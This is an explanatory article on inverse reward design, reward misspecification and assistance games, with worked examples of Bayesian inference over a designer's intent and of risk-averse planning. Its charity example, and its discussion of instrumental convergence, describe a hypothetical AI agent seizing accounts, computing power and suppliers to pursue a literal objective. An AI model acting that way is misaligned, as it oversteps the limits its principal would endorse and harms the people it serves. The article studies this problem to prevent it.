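# Inferring unstated limits from uncertainty about the objective: inverse reward design and assistance games

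## Stated objectives, intended objectives and unstated limits

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to pursue an objective. Designers usually write that objective down in advance, and the agent treats it as a complete statement of what they want. Two lines of research drop this assumption. In inverse reward design, the agent treats the written objective as evidence of what the designer intended. In an assistance game, the agent helps a person whose goal it cannot observe and must learn about while acting. Both approaches leave the agent uncertain about its goal, and researchers who favour them hope this uncertainty will make it careful where it has had no guidance.

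Suppose the treasurer of a small charity gives an AI agent a $40,000 reserve fund and tells it to grow the fund over the coming year. The treasurer is thinking of savings accounts and index funds. The agent has a login to the charity's bank, an email address and permission to buy software. It could persuade the board to give it sole signing authority over the charity's other accounts. It could rent a lot of computing power on the charity's credit to trade faster, or buy up the debts of the firm that supplies the food parcels and then dictate prices. Any of these actions might help the fund grow, and some might be legal. The treasurer would be appalled by them, but nobody had thought to rule them out.

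The treasurer is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The word comes from agency law, where a client who instructs a lawyer, for example, is a principal (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025). An *unstated limit* is a restriction on how the agent may pursue the goal, one the principal would endorse but did not express.

### Why a list of prohibitions stays incomplete

A longer instruction would not fully solve the treasurer's problem. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why, drawing on lawyers' and economists' long experience with contracts. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, foreseeing more of them takes effort that the parties may not think worthwhile, and some conditions are hard to describe in words that a court could check. Even a simple contract for a hundred pounds of peas for $200, due next Tuesday, leaves out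 what both sides would agree to if a hurricane destroyed the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI objectives face the same obstacles, so errors in stated objectives are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models.

People work under incomplete contracts all the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot whose objective counts only the boxes it moves with a person hired on the same terms. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over and the person walks round it. Law and custom add implied terms to the person's contract, and anyone who has grown up among other people can usually work out what they are. A human bookkeeper at the charity would need no clause forbidding a takeover of the food supplier. An agent that optimises a written objective has no such background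 unless someone builds it in. Without it, the designer has to specify what Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) call, in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, "the much larger space of what not to do". In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares devising enforceable restrictions for a superintelligent machine to writing "loophole-free tax law" for superintelligent tax evaders.

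Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that a designer can patch any particular loophole once someone has found it, but they see the number of loopholes as the problem. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a fixed objective must carry about the designer's preferences if a very capable agent is to pursue it without catastrophe. The bound multiplies the approximate number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome by the number of safe outcomes the designer must pick out before one of them turns out to be achievable. For a software agent inside a company, they imagine that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

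The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of any other. That is too pessimistic for the charity example, where the single instruction "do not take over other people's accounts" rules out many outcomes. A companion theorem allows for such grouping, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the list remains very long because similar outcomes tend to be either all achievable or all out of reach. They work this out only for a special case, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the difficulty than as an estimate of its size.

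### Reward functions, proxies and true rewards

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of *states* the world can be in, a set of *actions* the agent can take, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or course of action, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

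Work on inferring rewards usually adds a simplification, which is that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, or measurable aspects of what happens. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write the reward of a course of action as

r = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is the amount of some feature and each w is its weight. The form is still in current use, for instance in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which deals with robots that learn what people want when the teaching leaves some features unsettled.

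Two features are enough for the charity example: the growth of the fund in thousands of dollars, and the number of outside accounts, suppliers or computer systems that the agent takes over. The *proxy reward* is the reward function that the designer wrote down. The treasurer's instruction amounts to a proxy with weight 1 on growth and 0 on takeovers. The *true reward* is the function that captures what the principal wants. In this example, it might put a weight of −2 on each takeover.

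| Plan | Growth | Takeovers | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Expansion | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

An agent that takes the proxy literally chooses expansion because the proxy gives takeovers a weight of zero. The weight would be zero whether the treasurer had considered takeovers and did not mind them or had never thought about them, but the optimiser treats both cases as indifference.

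When resources are scarce, a robot that is indifferent to something a person values can end up minimising it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes that all draw on the same limited resources, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. If the robot's optimisation settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included one and score higher, so the state would not be final. In the paper's example, a recommendation system's objective covers advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but the person also cares about diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's overall utility rises for a while as the system improves its score,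 then levels off and falls.

The model assumes that more of whatever the robot's objective mentions is always better. The theorem as stated therefore applies to open-ended instructions like the treasurer's, but not to an instruction to grow the fund to $42,000 and stop. The attributes that the treasurer's instruction leaves out include the charity's credit, its staff's time and the goodwill of its suppliers.

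### Learning about the true reward

If the agent does not take the proxy as final, it needs a way to consider several candidate true rewards and revise its beliefs about them. The proposals use probability for this. The agent's probabilities for the candidates are called the *prior* before it considers the evidence and the *posterior* afterwards. To compute the posterior, the agent uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

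Suppose the agent initially thinks the treasurer is equally likely to be indifferent to takeovers (weight 0) or to mind them (weight −2). It then reads in old emails that the treasurer once turned down an offer to run a supplier's warehouse in return for a discount. Assume a treasurer who minded takeovers would refuse with probability 0.8 and an indifferent one with probability 0.2. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.1, so the posterior probability that the treasurer minds takeovers is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8.

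A treasurer who had only index funds in mind would be about equally likely to write "grow the fund" under either candidate objective, because takeovers were never considered. Since the two likelihoods are about equal, the agent still assigns each candidate a probability of about one half after reading the instruction. The missing mention of takeovers is therefore not evidence that the treasurer is indifferent to them. Inverse reward design expresses this reasoning as a formula.

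The emails are evidence from behaviour, and the general method of learning from such evidence is *inverse reinforcement learning*. It infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds good behaviour. In Russell's example, a household robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about how desirable coffee is. He adds that the robot should come to value coffee for the owner, not for itself. Since people make mistakes, the usual model assumes that they choose better actions more often, but don't always choose the best one. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) sets out a Bayesian version, which starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it using the observed behaviour.

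Behaviour can also fail to reveal what a person cares about, as Shah and colleagues found. Their algorithm infers preferences from the state of a room in which a person has already been active. An unbroken vase beside the person's route suggests that she took care to avoid it, so the robot avoids it too. But when the vase stood far from any route she would sensibly have taken, and the algorithm knew where she had started, her behaviour gave no evidence that she cared about the vase. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked straight through the vase. Similarly, a treasurer who has never been in a position to take over a supplier has had no occasion to show that they would choose not to.

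### Uncertainty, caution and limits

The charity example shows that an agent can be unsure of its goal without acting carefully, and can act carefully without respecting the limits its principal left unstated.

If the agent's odds are even, a takeover lowers the reward by 1 on average, so expansion has an expected reward of 8 − 4 = 4, against 3 for index funds. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore expands. Although it is as uncertain as it could be about what the treasurer thinks of takeovers, it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of a weight of −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, planning for the expected reward is equivalent to planning with the mean reward, so the uncertainty does not affect the plan. But Russell (2022) notes in *If We Succeed* that this averaging is valid only if the agent can learn nothing further. If it could ask the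 treasurer first, it would expand if the treasurer approved and choose index funds otherwise, for an expected reward of (8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5, minus any reward lost by asking.

An agent can also be cautious in how it chooses. *Risk-averse planning* favours plans that do acceptably under the worst plausible rewards, not only on average. Under the worst candidate, expansion earns 0 and index funds earn 3, so a risk-averse agent picks index funds at the same even odds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of planning in their experiments and acknowledge that it makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad.

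The cautious agent will still go ahead with the takeovers, though, if the gain is large enough. If expansion would grow the fund by $20,000, its worst-case reward is 20 − 8 = 12, so the agent expands. It is weighing the possible harm against the gain, whereas a true limit rules out some plans however large the gain. In the ethics of rights, the philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits *side-constraints*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* has a section on them. Teaching notes from Pomona College explain the idea through a sheriff who could do more good overall by violating an innocent person's rights. If respect for rights were a goal, the sheriff would have to weigh it against everything else at stake, but as a side-constraint it rules out the violation before any weighing begins.

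Few everyday limits are that strict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody minds a broken vase when the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients. An agent that could never make such an exception would serve people badly. Still, the treasurer would probably expect to decide personally whether an extra $17,000 justified taking over a supplier, and an agent that merely puts a price on takeovers has already made that decision.

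### Resources and power as the test case

Money, computers and authority help with nearly any goal, while knocking over a vase helps with hardly any. Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement of this idea, which he called *instrumental convergence*, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some intermediate aims make success more likely for many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that the usual candidates, such as resources, information and self-preservation, can mostly be classed as power. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire physical and computational resources as a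 precaution.

Philosophers disagree about how much the thesis predicts. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts in *Instrumental Divergence* that some aims are convergent but does not count power among them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law also matter. This is a good reply for agents that have such scruples. But an agent working for a principal has them only to the extent that its beliefs about the true reward include them, and the scruples at issue are the ones the principal never mentioned.

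Good intentions do not remove the problem either. Suppose the charity's agent is wholly devoted to the treasurer and unsure only whether the money will be spent on school meals or a new roof. More money, more accounts and more control over suppliers would help with both. This uncertainty gives the agent no reason to hold back, and may give it a reason to gather whatever would be useful in either case. Restraint has to come from something else, such as candidate rewards that penalize the gathering itself.

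This raises two questions. The first is whether uncertainty about the goal produces a limit on gathering power, or at most a penalty that the agent will accept when the gain is large enough. The second is whether any such limit still holds once the agent meets options that nobody had in mind and becomes able to exploit them. Capability matters because a clumsy agent could not take over the food supplier. In the model that Marklund and colleagues study, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the catastrophes come from extraordinary competence at pursuing a slightly wrong objective.

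## Inverse reward design: inferring the intended reward from the written one

The treasurer's instruction was a good guide for choosing among savings accounts and index funds, and became dangerous only when the agent applied it to takeovers. To account for this difference between settings, an agent using inverse reward design (IRD) works out what the written reward would have achieved in the setting its designer had in mind, then infers which true rewards could have led the designer to write it.

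### The reward design problem and its inverse

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated choosing a reward function as a separate problem. The designer chooses from a set of reward functions, and a *fitness function* measures how well the agent actually performs across a range of environments. If the agent has limited abilities, the best reward to give it may differ from fitness. For instance, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead may reach a distant goal more reliably if it also earns reward for getting closer.

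Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep this structure but place the limits on the designer, who can make mistakes. In their *reward design problem*, the designer imagines an agent in a training environment and must choose a proxy reward that makes it behave well there, as judged by the true reward. In the *inverse* problem, the agent sees the proxy and must infer the true reward.

| Ingredient | For the designer | For the agent |
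|---|---|---|
| True reward | known, but only implicitly | unknown |
| Training environment | known | known |
| Proxies the designer could write | known | known |
| How an agent behaves under each proxy | known | known |
| Proxy the designer does write | still to choose | known |

*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues that people should write reward functions even if the agent will not simply optimise them, because people often cannot directly command the behaviour they want. For example, nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by setting its motors by hand. An agent that infers goals from orders will also ignore any order that isn't optimal for at least one of the goals it considers. With a written reward, the agent finds the behaviour itself, and that behaviour is optimal for at least one possible goal.

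### What a proxy is evidence of

The method rests on the assumption that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy when the behaviour it produces in the training environment earns more true reward.

This fits the way people usually write rewards, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as trial and error. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell imagined a company that makes tidying robots and builds a warehouse full of mock living rooms. Its engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. If the robot knocks over lamps, they notice and add a penalty. If none of the rooms has a staircase, they don't find out what the reward makes the robot do at the top of one. The finished reward is therefore good evidence of how the engineers want the robot to behave around lamps, but poor evidence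 of what they want it to do near stairs.

The assumption requires somebody to judge the behaviour itself. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines methods that automate the trial and error. In its study with two participants, rewards from these methods could produce high benchmark scores through unnatural or even harmful behaviour. Such a reward would mislead an agent that took the resulting behaviour as a sign of what people want.

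### The likelihood, term by term

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the assumption into a probability. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and w a candidate for the true weights. The probability that a designer whose true weights are w would write w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

The vector φ̃ gives the average amount of each feature in the behaviour that the *written* weights produce in the training environment. The product w · φ̃ scores that behaviour with the *candidate* weights w, so it measures how satisfied a designer whose true weights were w would be with the robot in the warehouse.

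If one proxy leads to training behaviour that gives d more satisfaction than another's, the exponential makes the designer exp(βd) times as likely to write it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this form by assuming that a person settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this assumption, the exponential one has the greatest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. A wider margin gives a smaller β.

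β represents the designer's competence. When β is 0, the designer picks proxies at random and the agent learns nothing from them. As β grows, the designer becomes more likely to pick the proxy that produces the best behaviour in training. As β approaches infinity, the agent rules out every candidate under which some other proxy would have done better in training. The value of β depends on the units of reward. If the charity counted its growth in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the β for the same treasurer would be a thousand times smaller.

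Finally, Z(w) is the *normalising constant*. It is the sum of exp(β w · φ) over all the proxies the designer could have written, where φ describes the training behaviour that each one produces. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of all these proxies sum to one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

### A worked example

Suppose a robot has to cross a park, with a penalty of 1 for every step. A path over the grass takes 4 steps, 2 of them on grass cells. A path that stays on dirt takes 6 steps. The robot assigns equal prior probability to two values for the designer's true extra penalty per grass cell, 0.5 and 2, and assumes that the designer could have written either number. The designer wrote 2. A robot that minimises the total penalty exactly as written takes the dirt path, but it would have crossed the grass if the designer had written 0.5.

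| True penalty | Reward of grass path | Reward of dirt path | Probability of writing 2, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 − 1 = −5 | −6 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁵) = 0.27 |
| 2 | −4 − 4 = −8 | −6 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88 |

The posterior probability that the true penalty is 2 is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. The agent treats the written value as more likely but assigns a probability of 0.23 to the designer having made a mistake. With β = 3 the posterior would rise to 0.95.

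In this example, only the normalising constant distinguishes the two candidates. The dirt path has no grass on it, so its reward is −6 under both, and the numerator is the same. The grass path's reward differs between them, and the designer could have obtained that path by writing a penalty of 0.5. If the true penalty were 0.5, the grass path would have been the better result, so the designer would have made an error by not choosing it.

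The penalty the designer wrote is not necessarily the most probable one either. Suppose we add a penalty of 10 to the list of candidates and to the list of proxies the designer could have written. If the designer still writes 2, then under equal priors the posterior is about 0.42 for a true penalty of 10, 0.40 for 2 and 0.18 for 0.5. Penalties of 2 and 10 both send the robot along the dirt path, but a designer whose true penalty was 10 would have been a little less likely to write 0.5 by mistake, and so a little more likely to write 2.

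Unlike in this example, the designer in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model expects the robot to plan only approximately well, so it is more likely to take better paths but not certain to. In the original two-candidate example, a robot with a written penalty of 2 would then take the dirt path with probability 0.88, and one with a written penalty of 0.5 would take it with probability 0.27. Because the two proxies now lead to overlapping behaviour, the designer's choice between them is weaker evidence of the intended penalty, and the posterior for 2 falls to about 0.69.

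### Why the constant is hard to compute, and two ways round it

With two proxies, Z(w) can be computed in one line of arithmetic. In general, the agent has to solve a separate planning problem for every proxy the designer could have written, to work out how it would behave in the training environment under that proxy. With 20 features and five possible weights for each, there are about 95 trillion proxies. If the weights can take any value, the sum in Z(w) becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies.

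Bayes' rule also needs a second constant, which makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) points out that this constant requires no additional planning, because it sums over candidate true rewards and the agent can score behaviour it has already computed with each new set of weights. The constant inside the likelihood takes a lot of computation, and the agent cannot drop it because it differs from one candidate to the next. Statisticians call such likelihoods *doubly intractable*.

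Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. In the first, the agent draws a limited sample of proxies, solves the planning problem for each and sums over the sample alone. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself as one more proxy:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β w · φ_w) + exp(β w · φ₁) + … + exp(β w · φ_N)

Here φ_w describes the behaviour that is best under the candidate w. The 2017 paper prints this term without its exponential, and Hadfield-Menell's dissertation restores it. The dissertation also suggests that the extra term helps because the largest term in a sum of exponentials usually accounts for most of the total, and the best behaviour under w gives the largest possible term. In the park example, if every sampled proxy happened to lead to the dirt path, the sum without this term would be the same for both candidates, and the agent would learn nothing from the written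 penalty. Including the candidate adds the grass path to the sum for a true penalty of 0.5.

The other approximation borrows from inverse reinforcement learning. It uses a model that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues set out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which a person demonstrating a task follows a course of action with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. The agent sums over the courses of action available in the training environment and no longer has to solve a planning problem for each proxy. If S(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ) over all these courses of action, the approximate posterior is

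P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · [exp(w · φ̃) / S(w)]^β

The expression in square brackets is the probability of seeing one demonstration with features φ̃. Raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing β such demonstrations. The agent can therefore plan with the written reward in the training environment, record the average features of the resulting behaviour, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more competent the agent assumes the designer is, the larger β is.

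In the park example, setting β = 3 is equivalent to adding three imaginary walks along the dirt path. The approximate posterior probability of a penalty of 2 is 0.88³ / (0.88³ + 0.27³) = 0.97, compared with 0.95 from the full formula. With β = 1, the two calculations agree exactly because each path corresponds to one proxy.

### Lava, and other things the training environment never tested

Now suppose the robot leaves the park and comes across lava. The agent adds a third feature, the number of lava cells on a path, and gives equal prior probability to weights of −10, 0 and +10. Both paths in the park contain zero lava cells, so the lava weight doesn't affect the reward of either path. The likelihood of the written reward is therefore the same for all three weights, and each still has a probability of one third after the update.

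This holds even if the written reward includes a weight for lava. A designer who wrote 0 would have seen the same behaviour in the park with −10, so the 0 is not evidence that the designer is indifferent to lava. The treasurer's silence about takeovers is uninformative for the same reason.

The robot also has no more reason to expect the lava to be bad than to expect it to be good. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell remarked that, as far as the robot can tell, the red substance might as well be a magic carpet that carries it straight to its goal. The posterior alone will not keep the robot off the lava, and in the 2017 experiments worst-case planning kept it off.

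The lava weights end up equally likely only because they started that way. If the agent had begun with a probability of 0.9 that lava was harmful, it would have ended with 0.9. A prior can also link features to each other. An agent might believe that designers who mind trampled grass tend to mind other kinds of damage. Evidence about grass would then shift its beliefs about lava, even though the training environment contained no lava. Anything the charity's agent believes about takeovers after reading the instruction must likewise come from its prior, directly or through such a link.

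A feature can be present in training and still not affect the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of any feature to every course of action leaves the posterior unchanged. If both paths through the park had begun with one unavoidable lava cell, the robot would have learned no more about lava than it did from a park without any. Features that always occur together cause a related problem. If two sensors both detect grass and never disagree in training, the agent can learn their combined penalty but not how to divide it between them, which matters when it reaches a place where the sensors disagree.

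Mindermann and colleagues describe a case in which the feature varied but never affected the choice. Alice is setting up an assistant to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. With a reward that counts only price, her assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant switches to a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. Since the nonstop flight is the best whether or not she minds flying overnight, her reward gives almost no evidence about that preference. The assistant later buys her a cheap overnight ticket.

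More evidence can fill such gaps. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several training environments. The agent assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward, so it multiplies their likelihoods. Suppose the designer also writes a penalty of 2 for a second park, where the dirt path has length 7 and the grass path is the same as before. The posterior probability that the true penalty is 2 then rises from 0.77 to 0.95. To learn about lava, though, the agent needs an environment that contains lava, and the designer has to think of including it.

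Mindermann and colleagues instead have the agent offer the designer a small set of reward functions and ask which is best. In the ticket example, both options ignore stops, so Alice chooses between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one. Her answer shows how she feels about flying overnight, even though she wants neither flight. Small sets also make the normalising constant quick to compute, because the sum runs only over the options in the question. In tests with simulated designers, randomly chosen small sets led to better performance in new environments than full IRD after as few as five questions.

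### Reading a reward as a listener reads a sentence

People interpret one another's words in much the same way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, although the sentence would be literally true if they all were. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such conclusions by what else the speaker could have said, since a speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation.

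In recent models of pragmatics, a speaker chooses words for their effect on an imaginary literal listener, who takes them at face value. The real listener then infers from the words what the speaker meant. In IRD, the designer is the speaker, and the literal listener is an agent that optimises the proxy exactly as written. The IRD agent is the real listener, and it infers the designer's intention from the proxy. Z(w) accounts for the other proxies the designer could have written, which is why the park example gave no information without it.

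Jeon and colleagues combine the two kinds of inference in one framework, in which the agent treats whatever a person does as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, such as a written reward from a set of proxies or an instruction from a set of sentences. A robot told "Do not go into the water" should conclude that it is supposed to go somewhere, even though standing still would literally obey the instruction, because someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) likewise extends IRD from numerical rewards to ordinary language about rewards.

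The comparison also shows when an agent may draw conclusions from silence. If the treasurer had been looking at a list of investments that included a takeover and had not ruled it out, that would have suggested that the treasurer did not object. But the treasurer was not considering a takeover, and so had no reason to prohibit one.

### What the method takes for granted

All of this requires the agent to know the training environment. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this term can mean the place where engineers tested the robot, such as the warehouse, which the company will have on record. It can also mean the situations a person had in mind while stating a goal, which the agent has to guess. The charity's agent faces this second, harder case because the treasurer typed a sentence without testing anything.

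Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, study this guess in simulations of a guide who teaches a learner to pick mushrooms. The guide may be thinking only of the patch in front of them or also of patches the learner will visit later. Guides who think only of the present patch often tell the learner to pick a particular mushroom, or they exaggerate how good or bad some feature is. Those who look further ahead tend to give accurate descriptions that are useful elsewhere. If the learner knows how far ahead the guide is thinking, its inference is equivalent to IRD. Otherwise, it can infer this together with the guide's preferences, which leads to more conservative conclusions. A learner that instead assumes the guide is thinking further ahead than they are can do worse than one that takes the guide literally.

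The formula also treats the training environment as given. Hadfield-Menell noted in the interview that designers tend to pick environments that convey what they think is important, and that the model leaves this information out. If the robot company had put staircases in half of its mock homes, that choice alone would suggest it cared about stairs.

In the 2017 version, rewards are weighted sums of features, and the true reward, or something close to it, must be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot for which this fails because it perceives terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. No set of weights on the three colours is likely to reward the right terrain and penalise the rest. But the inference does not require weighted sums. The likelihood depends on the written reward only through the behaviour it produces, so the designer can write a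 simple reward while the agent considers more complicated ones. Mindermann and colleagues used questions about weighted sums to infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features.

The model of the designer's mistakes is also simple. It assumes that errors are independent and become rarer the more they would reduce the true reward in the training environment. In the park example, a designer whose true penalty is 2 writes 0.5 by random error with probability 0.12. But a designer who habitually underestimates the harm to grass might write 0.5 for every park, and the agent would count each repetition as independent evidence that grass hardly matters.

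## Why uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious

After its time in the park, the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. It must now choose between a detour over dirt and a shortcut that crosses one lava cell and saves two steps. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The right choice depends on both the posterior and how the robot turns the range of possible rewards into one decision. The usual method uses only the average reward and ignores how widely the possible rewards vary.

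### Averaging over possible rewards

The usual method is to pick the plan with the highest expected reward. If a plan has features φ and the weights w are uncertain, its expected reward is

E[w · φ] = E[w] · φ

A plan's features can be taken outside the average because they do not depend on which weights are true. For example, the shortcut contains one lava cell whatever the designer thinks of lava. The right-hand side is the reward the plan would earn under the average weights, so an agent that maximises expected reward ranks plans the same way it would if it were certain that the average weights were the true ones.

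| True weight of lava | Reward of the shortcut, compared with the detour |
|---|---|
| −10 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| 0 | 2 |
| +10 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Average | 2 |
| Worst case | −8 |

This agent expects to gain 2 points by driving through the lava, so it does. Greater uncertainty would not stop it. With weights of −1,000, 0 and +1,000, the average is still zero and the agent still crosses. If it instead thought harm more likely than benefit, with a probability of 0.5 for −10 and 0.25 for each of 0 and +10, the average weight would be −2.5 and the detour would be better by half a point. The agent would then take the detour because it expects lava to be harmful, not because it is uncertain about lava.

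Hadfield-Menell told Filan that, in practice, an agent maximising expected reward would not behave very differently from one optimising the written reward literally. For terrain missing from training, such as lava, the posterior average of the reward weight is the same as the prior average. If the prior is centred on zero, the agent gives lava a weight of zero, just as a designer who forgot about lava would.

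The example works only if the agent's doubt is about the reward. If lava destroyed the robot, an agent with a good model of the world would foresee that crossing it would prevent the robot from reaching its goal, and would avoid the lava even if it had no doubts about what its designer wanted. Filan therefore suggested a version in which the robot survives the crossing but people burn their hands when they touch it afterwards.

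### Planning for the worst case

A worst-case agent, like the risk-averse one in the charity example, compares −8 for the shortcut with 0 for the detour and goes round the lava. It would make the same decision if the unfamiliar cell were worth +10, because it would still consider the same three weights.

An agent with a realistic number of candidate rewards cannot check them all, so it samples from the posterior and plans for the worst reward in the sample. Ten draws miss the weight of −10 only 1.7% of the time. A disastrous weight with a posterior probability of 1% would turn up in about 10% of samples of ten and 63% of samples of a hundred. The sample size therefore determines how cautious the agent is. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell connects this to Value-at-Risk, a financial measure based on a low percentile of the possible returns instead of the average. The worst case in a larger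 sample tends to lie at a lower percentile.

The appendix to the inverse reward design paper gives two ways of taking the worst case. The first applies it once to the whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states the robot passes through:

choose the trajectory ξ with the largest value of min over w of w · φ(ξ)

The second applies it separately at each time step, where s_t is the state at step t:

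choose the trajectory ξ with the largest value of Σ_t (min over w of w · φ(s_t))

Suppose the robot has two sampled candidates. One gives lava −10 and ice +10, and the other reverses these values. A route that crosses one cell of each is worth 0 under both, so the whole-trajectory rule scores it 0. The per-step rule uses the first candidate for the lava cell and the second for the ice cell, so it scores the same route −20. The per-step score can never be higher than the whole-trajectory score, because the per-step rule can choose a different worst-case candidate at each step.

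The per-step rule also works better when the sample is poor. A route might cross three unfamiliar kinds of terrain, each with an independent one-in-three chance of being harmful. The whole-trajectory rule accounts for the full danger only if all three are harmful in the same sampled candidate, which happens about 31% of the time with ten draws. The per-step rule requires only that each terrain be harmful in at least one candidate, which happens about 95% of the time. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step rule substantially more robust, and they suspect that this is the reason.

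The per-state rule is also easier to plan with, because each state has one pessimistic reward and the agent can use ordinary planning methods. The whole-trajectory rule doesn't assign rewards state by state, so it needs a different algorithm. However, the per-state rule may make the agent guard against a reward function it has already ruled out. In the lava and ice example, neither candidate reward function penalizes both, but the agent avoids the route as if both were harmful.

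### Choosing a reference point

The −8 in the lava example is measured relative to the detour. Worst-case planning always needs a reference point like this, because the evidence fixes the differences in reward between plans but not their absolute rewards, so all the rewards under a sampled candidate could be shifted by any constant.

Suppose an agent has two candidate reward functions and chooses the action with the best worst case. Under candidate A the first action is better by 3, and under candidate B the second is better by 1. If we set the second action's reward to zero under both candidates, the first action's worst case is −1, so the agent chooses the second. If we instead set the first action's reward to zero, the second action's worst case is −3, so the agent chooses the first. The agent's beliefs are the same in both cases. If the candidates are equally likely, an agent that maximises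 expected reward would choose the first action either way, because that action is better by 1 on average.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely and that he took a long time to find out why. Arbitrary constants in the sampled rewards were deciding which candidate counted as the worst. The remedy is a *reference point*, a state or behaviour that all candidates must value equally. In practice, the agent subtracts a constant cᵢ from the reward under each sampled candidate wᵢ and looks for the trajectory with the largest value of

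min over i of (wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points.

| Reference point | What the agent tends to do when very unsure |
|---|---|
| The starting state | Stay where it is |
| The average features of the training behaviour | Try to reproduce that behaviour |
| The logarithm of the sum of exp(wᵢ · φ) over all trajectories | Choose a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate |

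With the last of these, a trajectory's score is the logarithm of the probability that an approximately rational person with weights wᵢ would follow it. A candidate therefore gains no advantage from giving every trajectory a high reward.

The training behaviour worked best in their comparison. They attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a route like those it had taken in training. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. For example, a robot whose test map had no dirt paths could not fall back on walking along them.

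In the interview, Hadfield-Menell concluded from this more generally that a designer who wants an agent to behave differently when it does not know what to do has to specify that behaviour, because the agent cannot infer it from its own uncertainty. Filan had asked whether an agent that guesses at its designer's intentions would be less predictable than a text editor that does exactly what its user types. Hadfield-Menell answered that the designer puts in the predictable part through the reference point.

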